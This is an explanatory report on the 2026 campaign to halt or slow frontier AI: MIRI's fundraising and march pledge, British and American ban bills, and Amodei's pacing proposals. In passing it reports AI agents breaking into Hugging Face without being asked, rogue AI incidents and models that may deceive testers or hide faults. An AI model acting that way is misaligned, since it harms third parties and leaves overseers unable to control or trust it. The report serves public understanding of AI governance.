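MIRI had relied on its savings since 2021. In December 2025 it held its first fundraiser in six years. MIRI (2025) expected to end the year with $10 million, after spending about $7.1 million, and wanted $16 million, enough for two years at the $8 million it projected for 2026. It therefore sought to raise $6 million, including up to $1.6 million in matching funds from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), a grantmaker that supports work on risks to humanity's survival.

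In its projected budget, MIRI set aside $3.2 million for outreach, up from the $1.76 million it spent in 2024, and $2.3 million for research. Outreach would overtake research, even though MIRI counted most of its governance team's work as research. The communications team had about seven full-time members, including Soares and Yudkowsky, and MIRI wanted more. It planned to write less new material in 2026 and to help other people warn their own audiences. It also wanted its governance team to turn the treaty work into proposals that politicians could use immediately.

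About 350 donors gave $1.8 million, more than 70 per cent of it on or after Christmas Day. With the full match, MIRI raised $3.4 million, or 57 per cent of its target. *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) describes this as MIRI's largest fundraiser ever. More than half of the donors were new, though returning donors gave 62 per cent of the money. Some of MIRI's old supporters therefore kept giving after it turned to politics, but the $1.8 million from all donors would cover less than three months of its projected budget.

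Two people then changed the picture. In January 2026 an anonymous donor offered $2.9 million to complete the goal, and shortly afterwards Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million. MIRI's total came to $16.3 million:

| Source | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Dustin Moskovitz | $10 million | 61% |
| Anonymous donor | $2.9 million | 18% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $1.6 million | 10% |
| About 350 other donors | $1.8 million | 11% |

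MIRI said its reserves had roughly tripled. The added money and the $10 million it had expected to have left would together last a little over three years at the projected rate of spending, or less if MIRI hired as many people as it hoped to.

#### Moskovitz's gift

Moskovitz co-founded Facebook. He and his wife, Cari Tuna, have been the main funders of Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 2025 and has paid for much of the AI safety field. Most of that field is incrementalist. Karnofsky, for example, had helped get companies to adopt responsible scaling policies. Open Philanthropy had funded MIRI when it was a research organization, but Moskovitz gave his $10 million after MIRI had turned to campaigning for a shutdown.

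His gift might make it easier for other organizations to call for a halt, since many of them depend on the same fortune and could reasonably have feared losing their funding if they did. It does not show that Moskovitz has changed sides, because a donor who is unsure what will work can pay for both approaches. MIRI announced the money as his own gift, without mentioning Coefficient Giving or saying why he gave it. Coefficient Giving has continued to support technical work on a larger scale. In September 2026, Scott Alexander reported on Astral Codex Ten that it was offering founders of new AI safety organizations up to $20 million each, twice what Moskovitz gave MIRI.

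MIRI's dependence on a few funders is also a weakness. Three sources supplied 89 per cent of what it raised, and it has not said that any of them promised to give again. The wider campaign depends on some of the same people. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, is the main donor behind SFF. RedState's *Dirty Little Secret Comes Out About Bernie Sander's 'Doomer' Push* (2026), a hostile article on a conservative website, quotes *Wired* as reporting that he also supports ControlAI. RedState found this suspicious because Tallinn led an early investment round in Anthropic, but a ban on superintelligence would probably make his shares less valuable, so his investment is a poor explanation for his support.

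#### What donors could not measure

Under MIRI's appeal, one reader asked for a list of its work and budgets over the last several years. He suspected that MIRI's habit of secrecy made it hard for ordinary donors to judge its work. A MIRI employee replied that the main reason was not secrecy but MIRI's wish to remain free to try unusual projects, each with a small chance of success, without justifying every one in detail. The employee wrote that MIRI was therefore asking only donors comfortable with that, and that people who wanted to buy a known product should give less to MIRI because it did not intend to become that predictable.

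The reader objected that other charities also change their projects often and still tell donors which ones succeeded, how they know, and what this suggests about the next ones. The employee replied that, in their personal view, the Agent Foundations research and the book had been great successes, and the research push of 2020 and 2021 had been a good bet that produced essentially nothing. But the employee could not say how a donor should use this record to predict future work, since MIRI meant to keep trying things it had never done before.

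MIRI's defence makes sense for basic research, where nobody knows in advance which idea will matter. It is weaker for a public campaign, because a campaigner can at least measure whether people who read the book changed their minds, or whether an official who attended a briefing later supported a stricter rule. MIRI seems to have recognized this weakness, since it hoped to hire someone in 2026 to measure which messages and arguments worked.

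### A march that needs 100,000 people

Visitors to the book's website can pledge to march in Washington, D.C., for an international treaty against superintelligence. MIRI will schedule the march only if 100,000 people sign up, and it aims to give them at least a month's notice. This was a cautious change from 2024, when Duleba had left protests to other groups.

Raemon (2026), who designed the page, explained the reasoning in *Conditional Kickstarter for the Don't Build It March*, posted around February 2026. He doubted that small protests achieve anything, but thought a crowd of 100,000 would show politicians that they would not be alone in speaking about extinction. A conditional pledge costs MIRI almost nothing to run, and MIRI could decide later whether to promote it seriously. He was not involved in other decisions about the march and was not speaking for MIRI.

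At the time of his post, 711 people had pledged, and he wanted more than 1,000 so that visitors would start to believe the march could happen. On 31 May, *March to Stop Superintelligence*, the pledge page, showed 1,056 pledges, about 1 per cent of the target, and another 1,896 people who only wanted news. At the pace of those months, roughly 100 new pledges each, MIRI would need more than 80 years to reach the target. By the end of May, a book that reached the *New York Times* bestseller list had brought in very few marchers. The May count may understate later support, because it came before the AI incidents of the summer and before Alexander recommended the pledge to his readers in September.

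Readers of Raemon's post suggested several reasons. On the page, marchers declare that everyone on Earth will die if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods. One reader broadly supported the march but thought this less than 50 per cent likely. The reader also disliked the claim that a ban in one country would not be useful, arguing that a well-timed American slowdown of a few months might help a great deal. Raemon agreed that the wording should leave room for people with other reasons for marching. He had also suggested a march to MIRI under the slogan "Build an Off Switch", which would have suited many incrementalists.

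Other readers wanted a lower threshold. One argued that a successful march of 10,000 would encourage people to join the next, citing the Moscow election protests of 2011, which grew after the first big rally. Raemon replied that the first of those rallies already had at least 50,000 people. He expected a march of 10,000 to take about as much work as one of 100,000, because either would require asking famous people for favours that he did not want to ask for twice. Another reader mentioned Greta Thunberg, who began her school strike alone. Her example shows that a tiny protest can grow, but not how often this happens, because people rarely hear about protests that stayed small.

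The same reader wondered whether MIRI had made the page mainly to answer people who asked why it wasn't marching if it expected everyone to die. MIRI has put little into the pledge, which fits that suspicion, but its website presents the march as one of the two main things a supporter can do.

MIRI staff have also appeared at other groups' protests. The organizer Michaël Trazzi expected about 200 people from 13 groups at a San Francisco march on 11 July 2026, and named Soares among its speakers. The marchers asked each AI company to promise a pause if all its major competitors credibly did the same. In *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, the novelist Sloan (2026) said he would not have joined a march against AI in general and came because he admired the precision of this demand. The demand was far smaller than MIRI's, since each company could accept it and keep developing AI until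 the others agreed.

### The split in PauseAI

PauseAI has much more experience of street protest than MIRI. It has local groups in several countries, and early in 2026 it joined a London march with groups that had other complaints about AI. PauseAI might have helped MIRI draw a large crowd in Washington, but it had divided. Alexander wrote in September 2026 that PauseAI Global and PauseAI US had "split acrimoniously". He sided with the global organization and called the Americans hostile and annoying, though not monsters. He did not explain the quarrel, and because he had taken a side, his account is weak evidence about who was responsible.

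Two of the global organization's leaders, da Rui and Fournes, described PauseAI US more neutrally, as a separate organization with its own leadership and approach. They argued that movement building could make good laws more likely to pass and that the AI safety community badly neglects it. They wrote that PauseAI was the only organization they knew of building such a movement across continents.

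The split weakens that claim most in the United States, where many of the leading companies are. Alexander could only advise Americans to ask the global organization about its plans for their country, put up with PauseAI US, or join a smaller group. The movement was too small to divide easily. The event page for PauseAI DC's *DC March for an AI Treaty*, which went from the Capitol to the State Department, lists only seven attendees. Online registrations can miss people who turn up without signing up, but seven is far below 100,000.

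### Alex Sobel's bill in Britain

ControlAI has focused on legislators rather than crowds. By the summer of 2026, the Labour MP Alex Sobel and more than 125 other British parliamentarians had supported its call for binding rules on the most powerful AI. With Sobel's support, ControlAI had earlier tried to put a definition of superintelligence into British law through its *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*. In September, Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligence.

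UK Parliament (2026) lists his motion for 8 September under the ten minute rule, which lets an ordinary MP make a short speech in favour of a new law. ControlAI wrote the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill for him. According to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*, the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg helped draft the bill, and the group intends the domestic ban as a first step towards an international agreement.

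ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, the draft it published before the introduction, defines superintelligence by what a system could do to the state. An AI system counts if it can seriously damage national security because it is able to neutralize or get around the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. This avoids any comparison with human intelligence, but officials can hardly test for it directly. The draft therefore also regulates what it calls precursors:

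- **Computing power.** The government would register the main suppliers of AI computing. They would have to record who uses it, how much and, as far as they know, for what purpose.
- **Dangerous skills.** These are breaking into computer systems, manipulating people into harmful acts, acquiring money, and developing weapons or similar technology, in each case without meaningful human direction. Developers would have to take precautions, such as filtering training data, to keep their models from getting materially better at them.
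- **Automated AI research.** It would be a crime to let AI systems carry out a substantial part of AI research unless a person had approved their aims and methods before each important stage.

Anyone who intentionally or recklessly worked towards superintelligence, or intentionally automated AI research in this way, could go to prison for life. A company could face a penalty of £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater. A court would normally order the destruction of the models. The rules would also bind the government.

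The draft would restrict far more than the word "superintelligence" suggests. If a company deliberately trained a model to be better at breaking into computers autonomously, the law would treat this as working towards superintelligence. If the improvement was accidental, a court would presume that the company had taken a substantial risk. Developers would also have to watch for harmless abilities that carry over into dangerous ones, and a model that writes better programs will often be better at finding flaws in them. The practical difference between ControlAI's ban and MIRI's halt would depend largely on the minister responsible. A strict minister could use these rules to stop much of today's frontier training without limiting computation, while a lenient one could write weak precautions and let most of it continue.

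The government refused to support the bill. On the day the bill was introduced, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that ministers were considering narrower national security measures. A few days later, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to adopt the bill, but the government told Stan (2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*) that a ban was not the right approach. This was fewer than the 125 who had backed binding rules, though ControlAI's campaign had much less time to collect their names.

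Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* gives 13 November 2026 as the date for the bill's second reading, the first full debate on its principles. It adds that the bill was unlikely to get much further. Bills from individual MPs seldom become law because the government controls most of the Commons' time, a point Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* also makes. MPs often use such bills to draw attention to a subject, and Sobel did this fairly well.

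### The Sanders–Casar bill and ControlAI's American draft

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of other advanced AI until a new federal Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then need the department's approval to deploy advanced systems. Other campaigners usually make the demands for a ban and a pause separately.

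The sponsors, Sanders and Casar, narrowed their definition of superintelligence between the two dates. Their first summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covers any system that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Many people would say existing chatbots already come close. The press release for the bill's introduction, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covers AI that exceeds human performance in most domains. Both versions also include any system capable of disempowering humanity.

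People who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison. Companies would face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty, which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) describes as a forced and permanent end to the business. The bill would also commit the United States to seek international agreements and use export controls against superintelligence abroad. Casar said it would immediately halt work on some other dangerous abilities, including AI that replaces people in developing new AI.

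The bill's permanent ban goes further than MIRI's proposed halt, which would not be permanent, but its pause on other advanced AI is milder. The pause would end once officials had rules and a review process in place, even if alignment remained unsolved. MIRI doubts that regulators could tell whether a frontier system was safe, so it has reason to fear that the department would approve the next generation of models. An incrementalist could welcome the same arrangement as a strong licensing system.

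Some people who build AI publicly supported the bill. The Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes two of them, neither speaking for his employer. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, thought superintelligence might turn out wonderfully or disastrously, and did not want anyone to take that gamble. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, thought the present course would most probably end in an existential catastrophe.

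The bill has little chance in Congress. Republicans control both chambers, President Trump opposes sweeping federal oversight, and the sponsors are two of the best-known progressives in Washington. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes the bill as a position taken by leading progressives. Bannon had signed the October statement, but the bill was introduced without a Republican sponsor, and RedState soon called it socialism. Smaller measures drew more bipartisan support. Mynet's Turkish news report *Yapay zekâda işler ciddileşti!* noted that in July Republicans and Democrats together sponsored an AI Kill Switch Act, which would require companies to remain able to shut down their own systems.

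According to the same report, ControlAI advised on the Sanders–Casar bill. It also has its own draft of an American bill, which Miotti says his staff have shared with congressional offices of both parties. The draft would ban superintelligence but leave out the general pause, so that AI development for defence and economic competition could continue. That may give it a better chance with Republicans who worry about China.

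The sponsors and ControlAI do not mention MIRI in their accounts of these bills. MIRI asks its supporters to contact their representatives in support of an international pause, and argues on its march page that a ban in a single country is not useful because others would continue. Miotti agrees that a national law cannot solve the problem, and both bills require the government to seek a wider agreement, but he is willing to begin with one country. MIRI spent 2025 making its case to the public and working on a model treaty, while ControlAI got a ban in front of legislators with a narrower demand.

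## 2026: calls to slow AI and the answer of shutdown advocates

While campaigners were proposing bans to legislators, people inside the AI companies also began to call for slower development, mainly because they worried about recursive self-improvement. In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* described how the company was handing a growing share of its AI development to AI systems. Anthropic wrote that this trend, if it continued far enough, would lead to a system that could design its own successor without people. The company said that this had not happened and was not inevitable, but that it could happen sooner than most institutions were ready for.

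Anthropic therefore wanted the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", Transformer reported that month in *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. A company can want this option without ever using it. Still, Anthropic was now talking about all frontier development, while its responsible scaling policy concerned only its own models.

### The employees' letter and Coxon's resignation

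In late July, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which is reprinted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. "Pacing" became the usual word that year for deliberately slowing frontier development without stopping it. The signers saw a real risk that automated research would speed AI up beyond anyone's ability to understand or control it, while every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development.

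The letter's signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Mowshowitz admired this, because people could sign if they wanted to be ready, even if they thought it was too early to act or doubted the worst predictions. Dean Ball, for example, had objected to the Statement on Superintelligence the year before and had since joined OpenAI, but he signed this letter. He did not know whether slowing down would ever be necessary, but he thought it would be negligent to have no plan for how to do it.

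Mowshowitz quotes a count of 546 signers from Anthropic, 350 from OpenAI and 199 from Google, or 9.8, 3.3 and 1.9 per cent of each company's staff. The staff totals come from LinkedIn and presumably include salespeople and lawyers, so the percentages are weak evidence of opinion among researchers. The senior signers, who include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, are more impressive. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the letter as companies.

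The employees' request is close to MIRI's off switch. They wanted to be able to slow automated research, while MIRI also wants to be able to stop all frontier training. Both would need many of the same mechanisms, since rivals would have to be able to check on each other in either case.

In September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that the companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". According to Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI*, his post had 153 million views in 36 hours. He told CNN that the danger might increase dramatically in 2027 or 2028, once AI systems could do AI research themselves. He also said developers who feared the technology kept going because they expected a competitor to take their place.

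Two of his former colleagues agreed with him about the danger. Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10 per cent, and said that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks said that senior employees were generally more worried than junior ones. Leahy and Alfour had complained in 2023 that people in AI safety hid such opinions, but Hubinger and Marks, both safety researchers, stated theirs publicly under their own names. Both still worked at Anthropic, though, and fearing extinction does not necessarily mean supporting a halt.

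### Amodei's three steps

A few days later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on the industry to improve its models' capabilities more slowly. One of his reasons was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its next generation. The other was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into the company Hugging Face, though nobody had asked them to. Amodei feared that in 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

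He proposed three steps, which companies and governments did not have to take strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives outsiders, from a group such as METR, lasting access like an employee's. They check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents and examine the training process as well as the finished model. Banking regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks in the same way. Anthropic committed itself to this step immediately.
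2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Competitors who agree to hold back a product may be breaking antitrust law, so governments would have to help. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI* reports that Amodei suggested limited exemptions.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China, and plan for the possibility that a signatory cheats.

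Amodei hoped this would gain a year or two before models reached critical levels of capability. Companies would use the time to work on alignment and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), improve their tests, and fix weaknesses in their security and monitoring. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that the industry should pace frontier development and promised that OpenAI would also admit embedded evaluators. He said OpenAI had been discussing pacing for weeks, according to Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’*. Elon Musk, who leads xAI, wrote that Amodei was right. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan. Musk soon added that research was unlikely to slow, although companies could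 keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding capabilities would not address Amodei's first worry, because a company could still use an unreleased model to improve the next one.

On 30 November Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), an outline for a law. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, the law would cover only frontier companies. They would have to assess the risks of a new frontier model when they began training it or using it internally, not just before releasing it. Government agencies or licensed testers would test the models, and regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use if they judged the risk unacceptable. Embedded evaluators would become compulsory. Amodei also wanted a limit on the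 speed of self-improvement, and capability thresholds that no model could pass without matching improvements in safety. He said that voluntary measures were not enough, because one company that ignored them could endanger everyone.

Anthropic meanwhile postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said no incident had caused the delay. It let the company move people to security work, where they found and fixed more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The delay was a real sacrifice for a company that had just gone public, but six weeks is short even compared with the six-month pause that Yudkowsky had dismissed in 2023.

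### Pacing, the off switch and a halt

Amodei's November proposals are definite enough to compare with what MIRI wants:

| | Pacing | MIRI's off switch | MIRI's halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| What stops | Training or use of a model whose abilities have outrun its safeguards; for a time, the use of much more capable new models to build their successors | Anything from one activity to all frontier development | Training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and research that makes general-purpose AI more capable |
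| Who decides | A qualified government agency, under national law | Any government that has built the switch, perhaps only the American one at first | A council that can act only if the United States and China agree |
| What triggers it | A model crosses a capability threshold, or is much more capable than the last one | Officials decide that danger is close, for example because an AI system has escaped | The agreement takes effect; nobody has to wait for a test result |
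| When development resumes | The developer shows that safety has kept up, or the waiting period ends | Officials end the order, after months or decades | The council lifts the limits, in MIRI's view only after many years of successful alignment research |

Pacing could become a halt if the agency set strict thresholds. For example, it might bar companies from training a model able to do AI research unaided until they could prove that such a model does not deceive its testers. Amodei concedes that powerful models may evade tests and that interpretability methods are still limited. If nobody could produce the proof, training at that level would stop, possibly for decades. If the agency instead accepted a good score on a set of tests, development would hardly slow. Diario TI notes that Amodei did not propose values for the thresholds, so nobody can yet tell which kind of law he has in mind.

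He prefers such thresholds to caps on computing power. The thresholds would allow large models that turn out to be harmless, while MIRI's ceiling would forbid them. But if an agency waits for a model to cross a threshold, a dangerous system may already exist by the time it acts.

### Why shutdown advocates were not satisfied

Miotti, the head of ControlAI, replied within days that slowing down "would do nothing to mitigate the extinction threat at hand". He argued that if nobody can control superintelligence, people will die whether a company builds it in 2028 or 2030. On 23 September, *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) urged governments to act immediately instead of waiting for another warning shot.

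"Nothing" is too strong, because two more years of research would lower the risk at least a little unless alignment research is useless, and even MIRI believes that people could eventually solve the problem. Miotti has a better objection, which is that pacing sets no point at which everyone must stop. If researchers still cannot align superintelligence after the extra year or two, the plan depends on an agency refusing permission or on companies holding back voluntarily.

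Miotti, who wants to stop only superintelligence, also complained that pacing slows all AI. He considers it too weak on superintelligence and too broad on everything else. MIRI could agree only that pacing is too weak, since its own proposed halt would prevent almost any new frontier model. Miotti saw signs that politicians were on his side, and quoted Vice President Vance, who had told AI companies, "if you're building Frankenstein, stop". Vance left each company to decide whether that described its work, and none of them thinks it does.

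The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström compared Amodei's proposal to telling someone driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, with no idea where the edge is, to slow to about 50. Häggström's answer was "You need to stop the car!" In December, he wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) that after reading the second essay, he should have said 85 instead of 50.

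A driver who can see forty metres ahead is safe at any speed that lets him stop within that distance. The two sides disagree about how far ahead AI companies can see. Amodei thinks that tests, interpretability and outside evaluators will let them see far enough, and that they will see further as they study more capable models. Häggström thinks they can see almost nothing. Christiano and Soares disagreed about the same question in 2023.

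### What MIRI accepts and what it rejects

MIRI saw the autumn as an opportunity. Its newsletter "Meeting the moment" opens by announcing that the global conversation on AI has started, which MIRI credits to Coxon's resignation, a series of incidents with rogue AI systems, and calls by chief executives and more than a thousand employees for a possible slowdown. MIRI also gave away a thousand electronic copies of the book and started AI StopWatch, a channel for news and analysis by its staff.

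MIRI also published a position paper by Aaron Scher, the first author of its draft agreement. Scher normally posts only his personal opinions, but MIRI's three leaders, Bourgon, Soares and Yudkowsky, endorsed this paper on the organization's behalf. Their joint endorsement matters because MIRI's staff have often differed in public about what to emphasize. The paper opens with the point that MIRI has warned of extinction for more than two decades and that the policy world has only recently heard of the danger. It then turns to the policies people have proposed in response.

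MIRI's existing proposals could include much of what advocates of pacing want, as first steps. The tools that the employees requested in July would fit the early stages in its May guide to the draft agreement without requiring anyone to stop training. So would the hotline for AI incidents that the White House announced with China in September, which Amodei also praised.

MIRI rejects the idea that such steps are enough. It said in its 2024 strategy that "nothing less than" a worldwide shutdown will prevent misaligned AI from destroying humanity, and its leaders have not withdrawn that position. Its draft agreement also rules out a short halt in which AI systems quickly finish the alignment research. MIRI sees the same weakness in Amodei's extra year or two. He expects properly directed AI to be among the best tools for defending people against badly built AI, but MIRI doubts that anyone will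 know how to direct it properly before relying on it.

Nicholas Thompson, the chief executive of *The Atlantic*, published an interview with Soares on 21 October. Soares put the chance that AI causes human extinction within ten years above 50 per cent, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Safety Leader Halts Retirement Savings*. Mint's *Why AI safety expert Nate Soares stopped saving for retirement* quotes him as saying that the solution "is to not build the thing that would kill everybody". He wanted governments to halt the training of general-purpose systems and let researchers concentrate on specialized ones, such as those for cancer research or safer self-driving cars.

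His estimate is far above the 10 per cent or so that Hinton and Hubinger give for the same period. It is lower than the near certainty of his book's title, but the two are compatible, because the title assumes that someone builds superintelligence, while the ten-year estimate also depends on whether anyone does. The headlines were about his retirement account, which he has not paid into for a decade. That shows he is sincere and was worried long before MIRI took up politics.

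Officials would find the exception for specialized systems hard to apply. A model that only predicts how proteins fold is clearly specialized, but one that reads the medical literature, plans experiments and writes the software to analyse them would be general enough to do many other jobs. It would also probably help more with cancer. Drawing the line where Soares wants would therefore give up some of the medical progress that Amodei most hopes for.

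### Amodei's reasons for not stopping

Amodei replies to the early campaigners that a pause in 2023 would have wasted the time it gained, because the models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant extent. Studying their alignment, he wrote, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls today's models an almost endless gold mine of insight into how to build AI well and what can go wrong.

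This helps to explain why Amodei changed his mind about slowing down, but it is a weaker argument against halting now. MIRI's draft agreement lets people keep using existing models. If these are an almost endless source of insight, researchers could learn from them for years without training anything larger. Amodei would also have to claim that at some point researchers can learn what they need to know only from more capable models. That may well be true, but each new model capable enough to help researchers understand dangerous systems is also closer to being dangerous itself.

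In November, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that its benefits are great, and that he believes companies can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

Amodei's worry about authoritarian states is a good reason not to stop alone. MIRI proposes a halt that also binds China, and it keeps a memo of Chinese officials' statements, last updated in October, to show that Beijing has been willing to discuss global rules for AI since at least 2017. Discussing rules is a much smaller commitment than giving up an industry. But Amodei's third step also needs an agreement with China, which cheating could undermine too. Pacing might be harder to check than a halt. Inspectors can enforce a ceiling on computation largely by tracking chips, while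 a rule about what a model can do would require them to test models inside a rival's companies.

Amodei also wants to keep advanced chips from China while the two governments negotiate. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he insists a slowdown must not let Beijing overtake the United States and its allies. Chinese leaders would then have to accept limits that preserved an American lead, whereas MIRI's draft offers them an equal veto and an end to the race. Pacing has the advantage that both governments would give up much less.

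Amodei's belief that companies can build AI safely is the most important of his three reasons, because the other two would not justify continuing without it. He argues that developers can make the risk very small by training, testing and monitoring their systems well, and that it is not a fixed probability like that of a dice roll. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei asserts this with little argument. He agreed that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but he thought that Anthropic was racing towards superintelligence to set a good example, and that even its best practices were woefully inadequate.

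MIRI accepts that care matters, but thinks no method known so far would work, however carefully a company applied it. A careful engineer can build a safe bridge because other engineers have worked out why bridges fall down. Amodei can answer that alignment researchers are now learning why AI systems fail by studying models that have misbehaved. The evidence so far comes from systems too weak to take over, so it cannot settle who is right.

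### The Great American AI Act

Shutdown advocates and incrementalists did not oppose each other over the Great American AI Act, which suggests that they are not two opposing camps. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released the 269-page draft in June, and Transformer called it the best AI safety bill yet.

The draft would give the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation a budget of $100 million a year and have it license independent auditors. Frontier developers would have to hire one. The auditor would judge whether a company was following its own safety policy and whether the policy was good enough to deal with catastrophic risks. The June text did not require companies to follow the auditor's recommendations, but an aide to Trahan told Transformer that the final bill would.

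In exchange, the federal government would override, or preempt, state laws on the development of AI models for three years. States could still regulate how people use the models. For instance, a state could forbid clinics to let a chatbot prescribe drugs, but it probably could not require a company to pass stricter tests before training a larger model.

Safety advocates split over this exchange. The policy writer Anton Leicht argued that the country badly needed to start building federal institutions for governing AI, and that waiting for a Democratic Congress to pass something better would lose precious time. Others pointed out that states had passed safety laws and Congress had not. If Congress then did nothing more, nobody could tighten the rules on development for three years. Some also feared that the clause would override state laws protecting children.

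Both sides wanted audits while development continued, so they disagreed about tactics within the incrementalist approach. A shutdown advocate could have taken either side. A federal agency with licensed inspectors would be a start toward the off switch, but three years without new state laws is a long time for anyone who shares Soares's estimate. No state can sign a treaty with China, so preemption would not directly affect MIRI's main demand.

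By November Amodei opposed broad preemption. He wanted federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed, which is hard to reconcile with the June draft. The draft also faced obstacles in Congress, where House Democrats did not want to give Republicans a success before the midterm elections and the Republican leadership was reportedly sceptical.

### Whether AI may build AI

The division was clearer over recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to design better AI. Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self-improvement*, which introduces a series by the Institute for Progress, a policy organization, says the biggest question in the pacing debate is whether to curb this use. In November METR reported that help from AI was making Anthropic's models improve nearly twice as fast, so the question was no longer only about the future.

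Amodei distinguishes AI that assists human researchers from full self-improvement, in which a system builds its successor without them. He would allow the first, but only after a delay. His proposed law would bar companies from using a much more capable model to advance the next frontier models for its first 60 to 90 days, with an exception for safety work. An agency could extend the wait. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version as an experiment.

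The proposals differ a great deal in practice. Suppose a company finishes training a much better model on 1 March:

- **Under Anthropic's own rule**, the model could start work on its successor on 15 March.
- **Under Amodei's proposed law**, it could start between 30 April and 30 May.
- **Under ControlAI's British draft**, it could never do a substantial part of the research unless a person had approved its aims and methods before each important stage.
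- **Under MIRI's draft agreement**, human researchers could not do the work either if it would make general-purpose AI substantially more capable.

Häggström was nearly speechless at the figure of 14 days. He assumed, optimistically in his view, that Claude would need six more generations of self-improvement to reach the level he worries about. Six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days. Amodei's 60 to 90 days would add 360 to 540, or roughly a year to a year and a half, about the amount of time he hoped to gain in September. Both totals are upper estimates, because the company could keep using the previous model for research during each wait. They also assume that competitors, who aren't bound by Anthropic's rule, don't move ahead in the meantime.

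Amodei argues that even a short wait keeps a new model from immediately working on the next generation, and that Anthropic may lengthen the wait. He is right, but two weeks would give researchers little time to find a fault that a model was trying to hide.

ControlAI's rule and Amodei's distinction both depend on people staying in charge of the research, which may be difficult. An engineer can think about one proposed experiment a day, but an engineer who approves two hundred a day has probably stopped reading them, even if every form still has a person's signature. A rule would have to specify how much understanding an approval requires, and following it honestly would slow companies down. MIRI's rule avoids this problem because it forbids the research whoever does it, but scientists would have to give up work they regard as ordinary computer science.

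In early December, no American law required any of these waits. Anthropic planned to begin the main training of its next model in January, or later if it was dissatisfied with its progress on safety and security.
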